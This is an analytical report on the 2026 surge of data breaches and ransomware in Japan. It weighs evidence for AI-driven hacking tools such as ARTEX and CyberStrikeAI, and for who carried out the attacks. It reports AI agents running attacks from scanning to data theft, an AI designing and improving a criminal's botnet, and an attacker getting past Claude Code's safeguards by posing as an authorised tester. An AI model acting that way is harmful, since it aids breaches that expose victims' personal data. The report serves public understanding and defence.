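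Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). Neither that report nor Coker's article includes comment from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or xAI.

### What ARTEX is

A Chinese security engineer who goes by the name Autumn published ARTEX in 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program was open source, so anyone could download, run and change it. AsiaOne reported that its GitHub page said it was for personal learning, code research and local technical checks, and that users should not test real online systems with it. An attacker could ignore these terms of use.

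ARTEX has no built-in language model, so the user connects it to an outside one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Its capability may therefore vary greatly depending on the model, and an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another.

An agent of this kind typically divides a penetration test into the same stages as a human tester would. It finds which of an organisation's systems can be reached from the internet, looks for possible weaknesses in each, checks which weaknesses are real and records the results. The language model chooses each step, and ordinary software carries it out. Lee reports that ARTEX can automate both searching for vulnerabilities and planning attack paths, which are routes through a system that may combine several weaknesses.

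Automated scanning is much older than AI agents. A traditional scanner runs a fixed list of tests and leaves a person to interpret the results. An agent can read an error message, guess how the site works and choose a test to suit it. This difference matters most for mistakes in a company's own website or app, because a fixed list of tests will miss many of them. 瀬治山 found that the attackers in Japan were looking for such mistakes.

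This way of working also leaves evidence on the attack servers. An agent needs settings that connect it to a model, and it often keeps notes so it can continue a long task. Investigators can find these files if the attacker does not delete or protect them.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. In a notice on GitHub, the developer cited misuse of the tool and said it would become closed source, with no more public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The notice did not mention the banks. The developer opposed illegal use, denied responsibility for it and said the tool was originally meant to help organisations test their security, a broader purpose than the private study and local checks that the GitHub page had described.

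Reuters found that the GitHub page for ARTEX was no longer available. Removing the page could stop new users from downloading ARTEX there, but would not affect existing copies.

### Signs of AI in victims' logs

In Japan, security specialists suspected AI before anyone had published evidence from a server. 井上 (2026) reports in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* that the contributors to 瀬治山's post of 7 October thought it had become harder to deny that attackers were misusing AI than to accept it. Another expert said in ITmedia's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの"超高速攻撃"か* (2026) that outsiders could not establish whether attackers had used AI in any particular incident, but thought it would be unnatural to assume that they had not, given the character of the attacks.

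On 9 October, the security company Cyber Security Cloud gave a more concrete example in 西川's *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026). 西川 searched traffic that the company had observed for the IP addresses that Macnica had told organisations to look for. Apparently the same attacker had used 326 addresses to send more than 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes.

The requests averaged fewer than four per address, so a website that blocks an address after ten suspicious requests, for example, might never have blocked any of them. But the total was only about 30 requests a minute, far fewer than an ordinary program can send. Programs could also switch between addresses long before AI agents existed, so neither the speed nor the number of addresses is strong evidence of AI.

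The order of the requests is more interesting. The attacker first tried to get past the login page with SQL injection, which slips database commands into what a user enters on a website. The attacker then logged in with their own account and looked for a way to steal other users' reward points. 西川 thought the attacker was judging each response before choosing the next step, and described this as behaviour "like an AI agent". This interpretation is reasonable, but a skilled person could also have changed approach twice in 40 minutes while a program handled the addresses.

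GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a Japanese security company, reached a similar conclusion in a post in mid-October (the 14th according to the post's URL, the 15th according to ITmedia). Daiki Fukumori, head of the company's cybercrime centre, said the attackers had almost certainly used AI, according to *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査* (梅林, 2026).

One sign the company described was the unusual way the attackers looked for flaws. Public notices about a vulnerability normally list the affected software versions, but these attackers were using AI to look for flaws in versions the notices did not mention. A company that checked the notices could therefore have believed it was safe. Working through one version after another is probably tedious for a person but easy for a language model, which makes AI a plausible explanation.

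GMO also described attackers who switched between hundreds of IP addresses to keep security equipment from blocking them, much as in 西川's example. Fukumori also drew on research into using logs to distinguish AI attacks from human ones. Such research could make the inference that AI was used much stronger, but 梅林 gives no error rate for the method.

Fukumori thought that skilled attackers had carefully studied where companies' defences failed to match the way attacks work, and were using AI to exploit those gaps. He did not think that AI had simply made attacks easy for everyone. By contrast, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said after the bank breaches that AI had made hacking easy even for people without special skills. The two views could each be true of different attackers.

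### ARTEX on a server used against Japanese companies

*相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), published by GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae on 19 October, gave the first public evidence from an attack server used against Japan. The company had investigated the source of break-ins at Japanese firms and found ARTEX there. It said this confirmed what it had inferred from the logs a few days earlier.

This makes the earlier inference more credible, because GMO had predicted AI from one kind of evidence and then found it with another. Analysts who see an "AI-like" pattern in a log could still be wrong, since GMO reported a success but did not say how often it had suspected AI and found none.

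Working with outside organisations, GMO found that the server had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business. As far as GMO could observe, nearly all its targets were in Japan. The company then looked for similar servers and found six more that used AI and aimed mainly at Japanese firms. Each had its own main targets:

- digital gifts and retail distribution
- education, gifts and printing
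- points-based gifts and marketing
- insurance and finance
- online shopping, media and logistics
- online shopping

GMO concluded that the attackers ran separate campaigns by country and industry and set up a different server for each. 瀬治山's impression was that they attacked public systems indiscriminately, but the seven servers together covered a wide range of businesses, so an observer who saw only the victims could easily have missed the pattern. Attackers may work through one industry at a time because its websites have similar functions, so a method that works on one gift site has a good chance of working on the next.

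The target lists of three of the six additional servers include gifts or points. The attacker in 西川's logs was also looking for reward points, and thieves had already turned points stolen from GMO Research & AI into gift card codes. That company belongs to the same corporate group as GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae. Points can be a quick way to make money from a break-in, but nothing published connects these cases.

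Eight of the Japanese companies that GMO identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October. This is the most important finding because it connects the AI-equipped servers to known breaches, which no one had publicly done in Japan before.

GMO did not name the eight companies or report finding their stolen data on the servers. A company's presence among the targets shows that an attacker was interested in it or tried to get in, but a different attacker could have caused the leak. Coincidence probably doesn't explain all eight cases, because only a tiny share of Japan's companies announced a breach in those weeks. However, GMO began its investigation with actual break-ins, so it was bound to find some overlap between targets and victims.

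GMO reported ARTEX on the first server it examined, but did not name the tools on the six others or explain how it determined that they used AI. It also did not identify the language models, as 梅林 noted. Finding a tool on a server does not show how much of an attack the tool carried out. Trend Micro has examined that question by comparing three sets of attack servers.

The published numbers support a narrower claim than the title of GMO's post, which states that AI was behind many of the sources of the recent attacks. ISR counted 114 incidents in media reports in October alone. That count includes other kinds of attack and continues past the date of GMO's post, but it suggests that the eight companies were a small part of the wave. The true number of breaches involving AI could be much higher, since GMO could examine only the servers it found.

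GMO attributed the leaks at the eight companies to a single group, based more on similarities among the servers and their targets than on the use of ARTEX. ARTEX alone is weak evidence because anyone could download it. On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described an espionage group that had also used the tool, together with DeepSeek and another commercial model. GMO passed its information to law enforcement and said it was still investigating whether the attackers had targeted countries other than Japan and South Korea.

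### JPCERT/CC's search for attack servers

JPCERT/CC conducted the largest investigation so far, working with security companies abroad. It found about 1,000 servers online since October that it suspected were bases for AI-driven attacks, according to *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Kyodo report on the findings of 14 November. JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted AI platforms such as ARTEX.

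Attackers appeared to be using the servers to look for vulnerabilities and try to steal configuration (settings) files, such as the one the intruder at Arcadia used. Some servers also held tools for analysing the internal structure of smartphone apps. JPCERT/CC believes that attackers studied the apps and then tried to get into companies' systems through the interfaces that connect them to the apps. 瀬治山 had found cases of this in Japan.

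These similarities make it more plausible that some of the servers were used in the wave of attacks in Japan. But Kyodo's report does not link any of them to a named Japanese breach or give the number aimed at Japan, and the servers may have targeted websites all over the world.

There may be far fewer than 1,000 attackers behind the 1,000 servers, because one attacker can rent many, as GMO's findings suggest. A server may have attacked hundreds of sites or none. ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, so some of the servers running it may belong to security professionals or to people trying it out. JPCERT/CC presumably considered this, since it observed what the servers seemed to be doing as well as what they hosted, but the report still describes them as suspected bases that "may have" used AI to find weaknesses.

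One server contained traces of a programming tool made by Anthropic. According to the report, this suggests that attackers had used AI to improve their hacking. Given the South Korean case, however, the traces don't prove that an Anthropic model was also involved. Finding them on only one server also doesn't show that the tool was rarely used, because many attackers may have deleted their session histories or kept them private.

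ARTEX was still on most of the servers that JPCERT/CC described in November, more than a month after its developer withdrew it. Some of these servers may have been running since before the withdrawal. Either way, existing copies remained in use after the project closed.

JPCERT/CC began its investigation in early October, so the 1,000 servers cannot show whether attackers used similar ones in the summer. The other server evidence is almost as recent. CrowdStrike described a campaign that started in late September, and the eight companies in GMO's report announced their leaks in September or October. Companies sometimes discover a break-in weeks later, so a few of those eight attacks may have happened in August. Investigators have published no sign of AI from an attack server for the breaches that first raised 瀬治山's count in July.

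## How much of the work did AI do?

Nobody has measured how much of the work AI did across the whole surge. The most detailed evidence comes from three hacking operations aimed at Japan. In one, AI agents ran almost every stage of the attack. In another, AI only helped an experienced hacker write tools.

### Who called the attacks "AI-powered"?

News On Japan put "AI-Powered Attacks" in a headline on 12 October, before anyone had published evidence from a server used against Japan. A week later, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae reported finding ARTEX on such a server.

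Anderson and colleagues, writing for Bloomberg on 30 October, described the whole wave as AI-driven. The experts they consulted thought AI agents and open-source hacking tools had made Japan's outdated systems easier to exploit. They also said hackers were using AI to augment their abilities, which is closer to AI-assisted than AI-driven. In the same article, Tom Kellermann of TrendAI attributed many of the attacks to LockBit and Qilin, ransomware groups that were active for years before agents like ARTEX became available.

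*South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 9 October, was more cautious. It said the authorities were still investigating whether and how attackers had used AI in many of the breaches. Its firmest evidence came from the attacks on South Korean banks. For Japan, it relied mainly on Nobuo Miwa of the security firm S&J, who said that AI doesn't get tired and that Japan was in effect being subjected to "carpet bombing".

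Some of the broadest statements were not about the Japanese breaches. Motohiro Tsuchiya, a Keio University professor who served on a government panel on cyber defence, said in August that AI had fundamentally changed the nature of cyberattacks, according to News On Japan's *AI Transforms Cyber Conflict as Deterrence Becomes More Difficult*. He was discussing cyber conflict in general, before most of the breaches became public. After the attacks on his own country's banks, South Korea's president said that AI had made hacking easy.

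The answer depends largely on how much AI use it takes to call an attack "AI-powered". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that people could assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", The Straits Times reported. If he is right and any use counts, nearly every attack in 2026 was AI-powered, in Japan and elsewhere, and calling the attacks that does not help explain why breaches rose in Japan.

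### Case A: agents that ran the whole attack

On 23 October, Trend Micro published a study of three sets of servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. The servers held hacking tools, target lists, results, logs and the attackers' command histories, so the researchers could examine how each attacker had divided the work between people and AI.

The attacker in case A used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool that had already featured in a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The tool divided the work among 44 AI agents, which looked for systems to attack, found possible vulnerabilities, checked which were real and exploited them. It also automated the steps after a break-in: sending commands to the captured machine, keeping access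 to it, copying out data and writing a report.

An agent in a system like this is usually a role with its own instructions, and many roles can run on one language model, so 44 agents are not equivalent to 44 hackers.

Over a short period in October 2026, the attacker targeted at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The attacker also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. For each of the 19, the researchers found a report in the same format with an index of evidence. They concluded that the platform had produced these reports through a structured process, rather than a person writing them as working notes. This is good evidence of automation, but the shared format doesn't show how often a person chose a target or approved a step.

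The reported results fell short of what the platform could do. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) describes the 19 organisations as targets of vulnerability checks, meaning the platform tested whether suspected weaknesses were real, a step short of breaking in. The Hacker News lists data theft among the stages the platform could automate, but reports no confirmed theft from any of the 19.

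### Case B: a person with an AI assistant

A person led the attack in case B and used a language model to plan and to build tools faster. The 24-day campaign in August and September included a successful theft.

The attacker got into a server for maps and geographical data that was exposed to the internet and still had its default username and password, which are often listed in a product's manual. From there, the attacker took land and commercial records, Windows login details and email data, The Hacker News reported. Logging in with a default password doesn't require AI, though AI may have helped the attacker prepare.

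The attacker also targeted platforms for building AI workflows, as well as services that run language models for their users, apparently to get a lot of AI capacity cheaply. An attacker who succeeded could run more agents at a victim's expense, and the model's developer would probably see the victim's account instead of the attacker's.

### Case C: AI only in the toolmaking

In case C, the researchers found signs of AI only in the development of the attacker's tools and scripts. They estimated that this attacker had run at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. The attacker targeted VPN equipment and other devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha that connect company networks to the internet, as well as servers running WebLogic, a platform for business applications. The attacker got in using published vulnerabilities, the devices' own management functions, or passwords and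 keys left in settings files.

The attacker's lists of WebLogic servers included servers at organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia, so Japan was one of several countries the attacker targeted. The Hacker News does not report how many break-ins succeeded or what the attacker took.

The researchers described this operator as experienced, with established practices for automating work and keeping track of evidence. A fast, well-organised campaign like Case C is therefore not necessarily the work of an AI agent, because a skilled person with good scripts can also attack many devices. However, AI-written code is not always recognisable, so the attacker may have had more help from AI than the traces suggest.

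### The same weaknesses as before

Trend Micro concluded that AI's role varied widely but that attackers still got in through old, exposed systems and faulty settings. The company told readers, as quoted by The Hacker News, that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although attackers can now try thousands at once. The three cases offer less support for the claim about scale than for the claim about weak points, because the only number of targets reported for any of them is 19.

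Trend Micro had sounded more alarmed two months earlier. Its review of the first half of the year, *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), said AI had developed from a supporting tool into an autonomous attacker that was beginning to handle every stage of cybercrime at "machine speed". The review's main example was JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack reported in July. An AI agent reportedly broke in, stole login details, gained wider access, destroyed data and left a ransom note. When a step failed, the agent diagnosed and corrected the error within tens of seconds.

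The August review and the October study are consistent because the review covered the most advanced attacks anywhere, while the study covered three operations that reached Japan. Only one of those three resembled the attacks in the review, and no known theft resulted from it.

One of the study's three cases was AI-driven, but this does not show that a third of attacks on Japan were. All three attackers had left their servers exposed, and more careful attackers may use AI differently. The researchers also had no evidence that the three cases shared an operator, and they did not know which AI models the attackers had used or how far the attacks extended into other regions.

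### What AI may have changed

AI could have let attackers try more targets, work faster, manage with less skill or write better Japanese. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

The best-documented measure for Japan is the number of targets. GMO found about 20 Japanese companies among the targets of one server, and Trend Micro found at least 16 Japanese organisations in case A. These counts measure what attackers did with AI, but showing how much more they did because of it would require a comparison with similar attackers who worked without AI. Miwa's phrase "carpet bombing" is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

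Researchers outside the security industry also expected AI to increase the scale of attacks. *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (佐々木, 2026), a commentary for the Defence Ministry's research institute, discussed a reported attack on Mexican government bodies. The attacker reportedly got past Claude Code's safeguards by posing as an authorised tester, and turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused. Press reports said the attack leaked the tax and personal records of more than 195 million people, which is more than Mexico's population. Two of the alleged victims, the electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, denied suffering any damage. The case suggests how much one attacker might attempt with AI, but the extent of the damage is disputed.

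The speed of AI-assisted cybercrime has been easier to measure outside Japan. Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* (2026) covers 200 session logs left by a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's counterpart to Claude Code, in March and April 2026. The criminal ran a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and moved its control system to a new server in six minutes. The AI designed the system, wrote the code, installed it and fixed the errors. It also suggested 59 improvements the criminal had not asked for.

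In one case, the criminal did only 11% of the work. That figure covers one person over about a month, but no published figure for Japan answers the question nearly as directly. Any such percentage also depends on what counts as a piece of work. Deciding whom to rob may take a single sentence, while installing a server takes dozens of commands.

CrowdStrike (2026) also measured how quickly attackers worldwide exploited vulnerabilities once somebody had published demonstration code. In the first half of 2026, 88% of such exploitation that the company observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. This is a good reason to install updates quickly, but the figure does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not. It also has little bearing on mistakes in a single company's website, for which nobody publishes demonstration code.

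The speeds known from Japan are less dramatic, and a person with ordinary software could have matched them. The intruder at Arcadia took about ten hours to get from the first connection to the secret key, and the suspicious requests that 西川 studied arrived at about 30 a minute.

Claims about attackers' skill are mostly expert opinion, although one has some evidence behind it. The Straits Times reported that CrowdStrike thought the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks probably could not have carried them out without AI. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president at the company, called the hacker's capabilities effective but "not terribly sophisticated". CrowdStrike had read records of the attacker's sessions with AI, but its conclusion is still a judgement about what one person could have done without AI. Experienced attackers use AI too, as the operator in case C did.

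The platform in case A let attackers generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese, but neither TECH+ nor The Hacker News reports whether anyone was fooled. Miwa's view that AI has largely erased the language barrier is still an opinion, and better Japanese would do little to explain the thefts from websites.

### A rough check on AI's share

GMO identified eight companies that had announced leaks and were also targeted by the AI-using servers it examined. Macnica counted 119 leaks through web systems by 6 October. Eight is 6.7% of 119.

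The two numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Macnica's count starts in January, while all eight companies announced their leaks in September or October. GMO published on 19 October, so its number could include announcements made after Macnica stopped counting.

TrendAI's *Deep Research*, a page of the company's studies, gives 607 security incidents disclosed by Japanese organisations from January to September, compared with 594 in all of 2025. This is very probably the source of the unattributed "over 600" that appeared in the press in October. The table shows the same eight companies as a share of different totals.

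| Total used | Number | Eight companies as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Macnica: web leaks, July to 6 October | 81 | 9.9% |
| ISR: incidents in media reports, October | 114 | 7.0% |
| Macnica: web leaks, January to 6 October | 119 | 6.7% |
| TrendAI: disclosed incidents, January to September | 607 | 1.3% |
| Privacy regulator: reports of unauthorised access, September to 16 October | 1,133 | 0.7% |

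The true figure could be lower than any of these percentages, because other attackers may have caused some of the eight leaks without AI. Even where the server's owner was responsible, the AI may have found the website and a person may have broken in. The published evidence doesn't establish that any of the eight leaks came from an AI-driven attack.

The true figures could also be higher. GMO stressed that its findings covered only what it could observe. A later Japan-led investigation found about 1,000 suspected servers, so GMO probably saw a small part of the activity. Some targets may have lost data without noticing or announcing it. An attacker who uses a chatbot on a home computer to write a script may also leave no trace of it on any server.

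Investigators could make a better estimate by taking a random sample of the 119 breaches, tracing each one to its source and recording what AI did at each stage. Nobody has published such a study, and it would be difficult because most of the companies have not explained how the intruders got in.

Macnica counted about 60 more web breaches from July to 6 October than there would have been at the January to June pace. AI could account for the whole increase only if about 60 breaches wouldn't have happened without it, and the published evidence covers eight at most.

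### Would ordinary hacking explain the wave?

A sceptic can explain much of the surge without AI. Most of the weaknesses investigators have described are old, and Kellermann attributed many of the attacks to established gangs. The companies that warn most loudly about AI also sell protection against it. On 19 October, four days before the study of the three cases, Trend Micro (2026) announced an initiative worth up to ¥10 billion to strengthen Japanese organisations' security, including access to its own AI security product. CrowdStrike published its figures on attackers' speed with advice to use AI for defence.

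Trend Micro's commercial interest is a reason to discount phrases such as "machine speed", which nobody can check. There is less reason to doubt its account of what was on the servers. Saying that all three attackers relied on autonomous agents would have helped it sell more, but it reported that two did not. It also has a commercial interest in emphasizing old systems and faulty settings, because it sells tools for finding them.

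The argument about established gangs applies mainly to ransomware, which LockBit and Qilin are known for. Macnica's count excludes ransomware, so the gangs' involvement elsewhere does not explain why thefts from websites rose. Established gangs can also use new tools.

The old weaknesses were there in 2025 too, so they cannot explain the increase by themselves. Studying each site to find a single company's mistakes used to take so long that it was hardly worth an attacker's time, but an AI agent can do much of that work. This would explain both the faster pace and the odd range of victims, and it is probably the best argument that AI played a large role.

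But the pace of attacks is less certain than it appears from Macnica's count. According to The Straits Times, TrendAI recorded 86 incidents in September, about 18% more than in August and 37% more than in July, which implies about 73 in August and 63 in July. Subtracting all three months from TrendAI's total of 607 leaves an average of about 64 a month for January to June. On this wider count, July was an ordinary month and September was about a third above the January to June average. A few groups becoming more active could have caused that rise, with or without AI.

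The steeper rise in web leaks needs more explaining. Some kind of automation could well explain it, but that includes ordinary scripts, as case C shows. AI is the better explanation if attackers found mistakes that a fixed list of tests would miss, on more sites than people could have studied by hand. 瀬治山's log analysis supports the first condition. Nobody has published the figures needed to test the second, such as how many sites each attacker examined before and after adopting an agent.

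"AI-powered" is therefore too strong a term for the whole wave. "AI-driven" fits case A and "AI-assisted" fits the other two, but for most of the breaches nobody outside the investigations can say which term applies, if either.

The balance may change quickly. The analyst Ken Sajo said in November that AI attacks were still at an early stage and that more sophisticated ones would increase, according to The Straits Times. Case A gives this forecast some support, since its operator had already automated the process from the first scan to the theft of data. A similar platform would be much more dangerous if it could get past the checks and into the systems more often, even if it looked for the same weaknesses.

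## Who carried out the attacks?

Most of the attackers remain unidentified. The evidence is best for ransomware because the groups behind it announce their victims, and they have claimed at least five of the year's attacks on Japanese companies or their subsidiaries. Investigators of the thefts from websites have found some of the servers used against Japan but have not publicly named anyone who ran them. The evidence that a foreign government was involved is weaker still and comes mainly from a suspected link between one ransomware group and North Korean hackers.

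### Ransomware for rent

Criminals known as affiliates carry out some of the attacks made in the name of Qilin, the ransomware group that claimed the 2025 attack on the brewer Asahi. Qilin, which appeared in 2022 under the name Agenda, rents its tools to affiliates for a percentage of the ransom, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). The affiliate usually chooses a victim, breaks in and runs the ransomware. Qilin supplies software that affiliates can adapt to each target and a website where it publishes proof of break-ins, according to Trend Micro. LockBit, an older group, works in much the same way.

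Qilin carried out more attacks worldwide than any other ransomware group in 2025, according to *ランサムウェア グループ Qilin(キリン、キーリン)とは手口・国内被害一覧・対策【随時更新】* (三村, 2025). Over four years it demanded $2.9 billion and received more than $140 million, or about 5%.

Many different people could be behind an attack attributed to Qilin. News On Japan's *Hackers Warn Japan Has One of World's Worst Cybersecurity* reports that the group told the Japanese television network JNN it cooperates with "more than 300 anonymous individuals". A criminal group has reason to exaggerate its size, but Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, has also found that tactics vary among Qilin's affiliates. Some affiliates may have ties to former Soviet countries, including the Baltic states. In an earlier study, Cisco Talos found that some of an attacker's scripts used character encodings typical of Eastern Europe or a Russian-speaking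 region. It warned that the attacker could have chosen these encodings to mislead investigators.

Police disrupted the LockBit group in February 2024, and Cisco Talos saw none of its attacks in Japan in the first half of 2025. *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026), another Cisco Talos study, reports that a version called LockBit 5.0 was again among the ransomware found there between January and July 2026.

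### Qilin's share of the attacks on Japan

The National Police Agency has found that Qilin hit 53 companies in Japan, according to a headline that The Straits Times ran alongside Sim and Teo's article of 16 October. The headline doesn't state the period covered, which is probably well over a year. Cisco Talos attributed 22 of Japan's 134 ransomware incidents in 2025 to Qilin, and Takeda found seven more from January to July 2026, for a total of 29 in 19 months. The police also hear from victims that never go public, which could explain much of the difference between the two counts.

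A shorter period would be hard to reconcile with the other figures. If all 53 attacks had happened in the first half of 2026, Qilin would have caused 43% of the 123 ransomware cases in the police total that Jiji Press reported, whereas its share in Takeda's count was 8%.

Takeda found 90 Japanese organisations hit by ransomware in those seven months. A newer group called The Gentlemen was responsible for 14 of the attacks. Qilin was responsible for seven, as was SafePay, another group that had become more active. Smaller groups or unidentified attackers carried out the rest. Very few of the groups active in Japan a year earlier were still active there, but the new groups may include some of the same attackers, because affiliates can move from one group to another.

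### Attacks that a group claimed

Ransomware groups publicly claimed these attacks in 2026:

- **Anabuki Kosan**, a property company: Qilin listed it as a victim on 10 February. SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence*, a database of such listings, records the attack only as claimed.
- **Nidec Chaun Choung**, the motor maker's Taiwanese subsidiary: BlackField claimed the attack, as The Record reported.
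- **Nichirei**, the frozen-food maker: A group called RansomHouse claimed the July attack, according to Jiji Press' *Hacker Group Claims to Be Behind Nichirei Cyberattack* (2026). Nichirei said it knew of the claim but gave no details of the attack.
- **Ikegami Tsushinki**, a maker of broadcasting equipment: In September, Qilin claimed to have taken 106,288 files and published samples. The company confirmed only a possible attack, according to 三村 (2026), in *池上通信機がサイバー攻撃を調査 ランサムウェア グループ Qilinが66GB・10万超ファイル窃取を主張*.
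- **Keio**, a railway group: Ransomware hit several of its companies on 26 September and put some hotel reservation services out of action. Qilin's claim came to light on 16 October, with 27 images of supposed company documents and a countdown, according to News On Japan's *Qilin Threatens to Release Data Stolen in Keio Railway Cyberattack*. Keio had not established whether the documents were genuine.

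A ransomware group's claim of responsibility is fairly good evidence when the company has confirmed an attack, because a group that often claimed other groups' attacks would find it harder to frighten the next victim into paying. Qilin's claim against Asahi also held up. It began with 29 images of alleged internal documents, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan's Asahi Hack That Halted Beer Production Claimed by Qilin Ransomware Group* (2025), and the attackers later leaked financial records, contracts and employee data.

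There is less evidence about who attacked Nichirei. Nobuo Miwa of S&J confirmed that RansomHouse had posted a statement on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, but this does not show that the group's claim is true.

Claims of responsibility also leave out some active groups. Groups usually publicly name victims that refuse to pay, so a company that pays quickly may never be named. No group had claimed the 2026 ransomware attack on the Washington Hotel chain when ThaiCERT published *Washington Hotel Hit by Ransomware Attack, Enterprise Business Data Impacted*.

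### Russian-speaking groups and North Korea

Tom Kellermann of TrendAI attributed many of the attacks to LockBit and Qilin, which he described as Russian-speaking groups. He told Anderson and colleagues that the groups were suspected of working with North Korean hackers in some cases.

The published ransomware figures give some support to Kellermann's view of who was responsible. Takeda thought Russian speakers might be involved in The Gentlemen's attacks. The Gentlemen and Qilin account for 21 of the 90 victims, or 23%, and some of the smaller groups may be Russian-speaking too. Jiji Press describes RansomHouse as Russian. But LockBit, the first group Kellermann named, had fewer than seven victims in Takeda's count. It may have become more active after July, and Kellermann may have seen cases that are not public.

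Nobody has published evidence that LockBit or Qilin carried out the thefts from websites.

The suspected North Korean link predates the 2026 surge. TT Malware Log, a blog that collects news about malicious software, lists a December 2025 report that the security company ESET had found Qilin working with Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. This is plausible because Qilin runs a rental business that North Korean hackers could join as affiliates. Trend Micro also reported that Qilin joined an alliance with LockBit and a third group, DragonForce, in September 2025. None of these reports connects North Korea to an attack on a particular Japanese company in 2026.

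### The suspect in the South Korean case

The only public description of a possible operator of the AI-using servers comes from the attacks on South Korean banks. According to AsiaOne, CrowdStrike alleged that the attacker might be a person in Guangdong, a province in southern China. CrowdStrike based this on personal details in the attacker's request for a CV, which it thought were probably the attacker's own.

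The person described in the CV may not have carried out the attacks. A criminal could use a false CV to apply for work, or write one for somebody else, and several people may have shared the account. A man who answered a phone number given in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. South Korean police had opened an investigation only that week.

CrowdStrike called the attacker an "unknown threat actor" in the title of its report and did not attribute the campaign as a whole to any group it tracks. It judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, citing the use of ARTEX and prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are the better evidence, because people anywhere could download ARTEX.

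The allegation does not cover Japan. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae inferred that attackers were using the same method against Japanese companies, but that would not show that the same person was responsible.

### Did one group cause several of the Japanese leaks?

GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae thought so, based on the seven attack servers it had found and the eight targeted companies that had announced leaks.

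A list of target companies on one server is good evidence that attacks on those companies are connected, since whoever controlled the server presumably chose them all. If several of them then lost data within a few weeks, one operator or team is the natural suspect. However, two criminals can share a server, or one can sell access to another.

It is harder to show that one group ran all seven servers. They shared a focus on Japan and on particular industries, but GMO found six of them by looking for servers like the first, and that search accounts for some of the similarity. Separate groups might also divide their work by industry.

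GMO has not published how the eight companies were spread across the seven servers. If most of them were on one server's list, GMO's conclusion would be fairly strong even if different people ran the other servers. If the companies were scattered across all seven, the conclusion would depend on showing that the same people ran the servers.

Linking the attacks to a single attacker would take evidence that separate attackers are unlikely to share, such as the same private login key or the same stolen files on two servers. CrowdStrike had such a link in South Korea, where a document on one server contained the address of another. Shared use of ARTEX is not enough. GMO may have stronger evidence that it has not published, as it was sharing its findings with law enforcement.

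### Was a foreign government involved?

Harumichi Yuasa, a dean at Meiji University in Tokyo, told Sim and Teo that there was no evidence of direct state involvement as of mid-October. He thought the attackers were looking for large stores of personal data to sell quickly on underground markets. Other experts told Sim and Teo that the motive was mainly financial.

The choice of victims fits that view. Karaoke and hamburger chains are unlikely to hold state secrets, and some of the attackers were after reward points. This does not rule out a government, because an intelligence service might also want millions of names, addresses and birth dates. The November breach at the space agency JAXA looks more like espionage than the others, but the type of victim alone cannot show who was responsible.

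Japanese authorities have blamed a state for cyberattacks before. In January 2025 the National Police Agency linked a hacking group called MirrorFace to China, according to ABC News' *Japan links hacker MirrorFace to dozens of cyberattacks targeting security, tech data*. The agency had studied the targets, methods and infrastructure of attacks between 2019 and 2024, which hit the foreign and defence ministries and the space agency JAXA, among others.

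The police do not appear to have linked the 2026 wave to a state. That is only weak evidence that no state was involved, because the MirrorFace announcement came at least five years after the first attacks it covered. Beijing does not seem to have commented on the Japanese breaches. China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean banks.

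Lazarus works for the North Korean government, so if its members rented Qilin's tools, an attack could look like ordinary extortion and still raise money for that government. Yuasa's statement that there was no evidence of "direct" involvement does not rule this out.

### One wave or several?

More than one group almost certainly carried out the attacks. In July The Record found no evidence connecting the breaches at Aflac Japan, KDDI, Nidec's subsidiary and Sapporo's foreign subsidiaries, and later events support this view. Three groups claimed the five ransomware attacks listed above, and Takeda's count includes several more.

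Ransomware and web breaches also seem to have risen and fallen separately. Takeda's ransomware count peaked at 19 incidents in April, and its total for January to July was only four higher than a year earlier. Macnica's count of web breaches stayed low until June and then rose steeply. If a single campaign were behind both, ransomware would probably have risen more clearly in July.

Some connections between the web breaches are well established, such as those among Scala Communications' clients and those among Arcadia's clients. GMO's target lists suggest that some breaches of separate companies were also connected.

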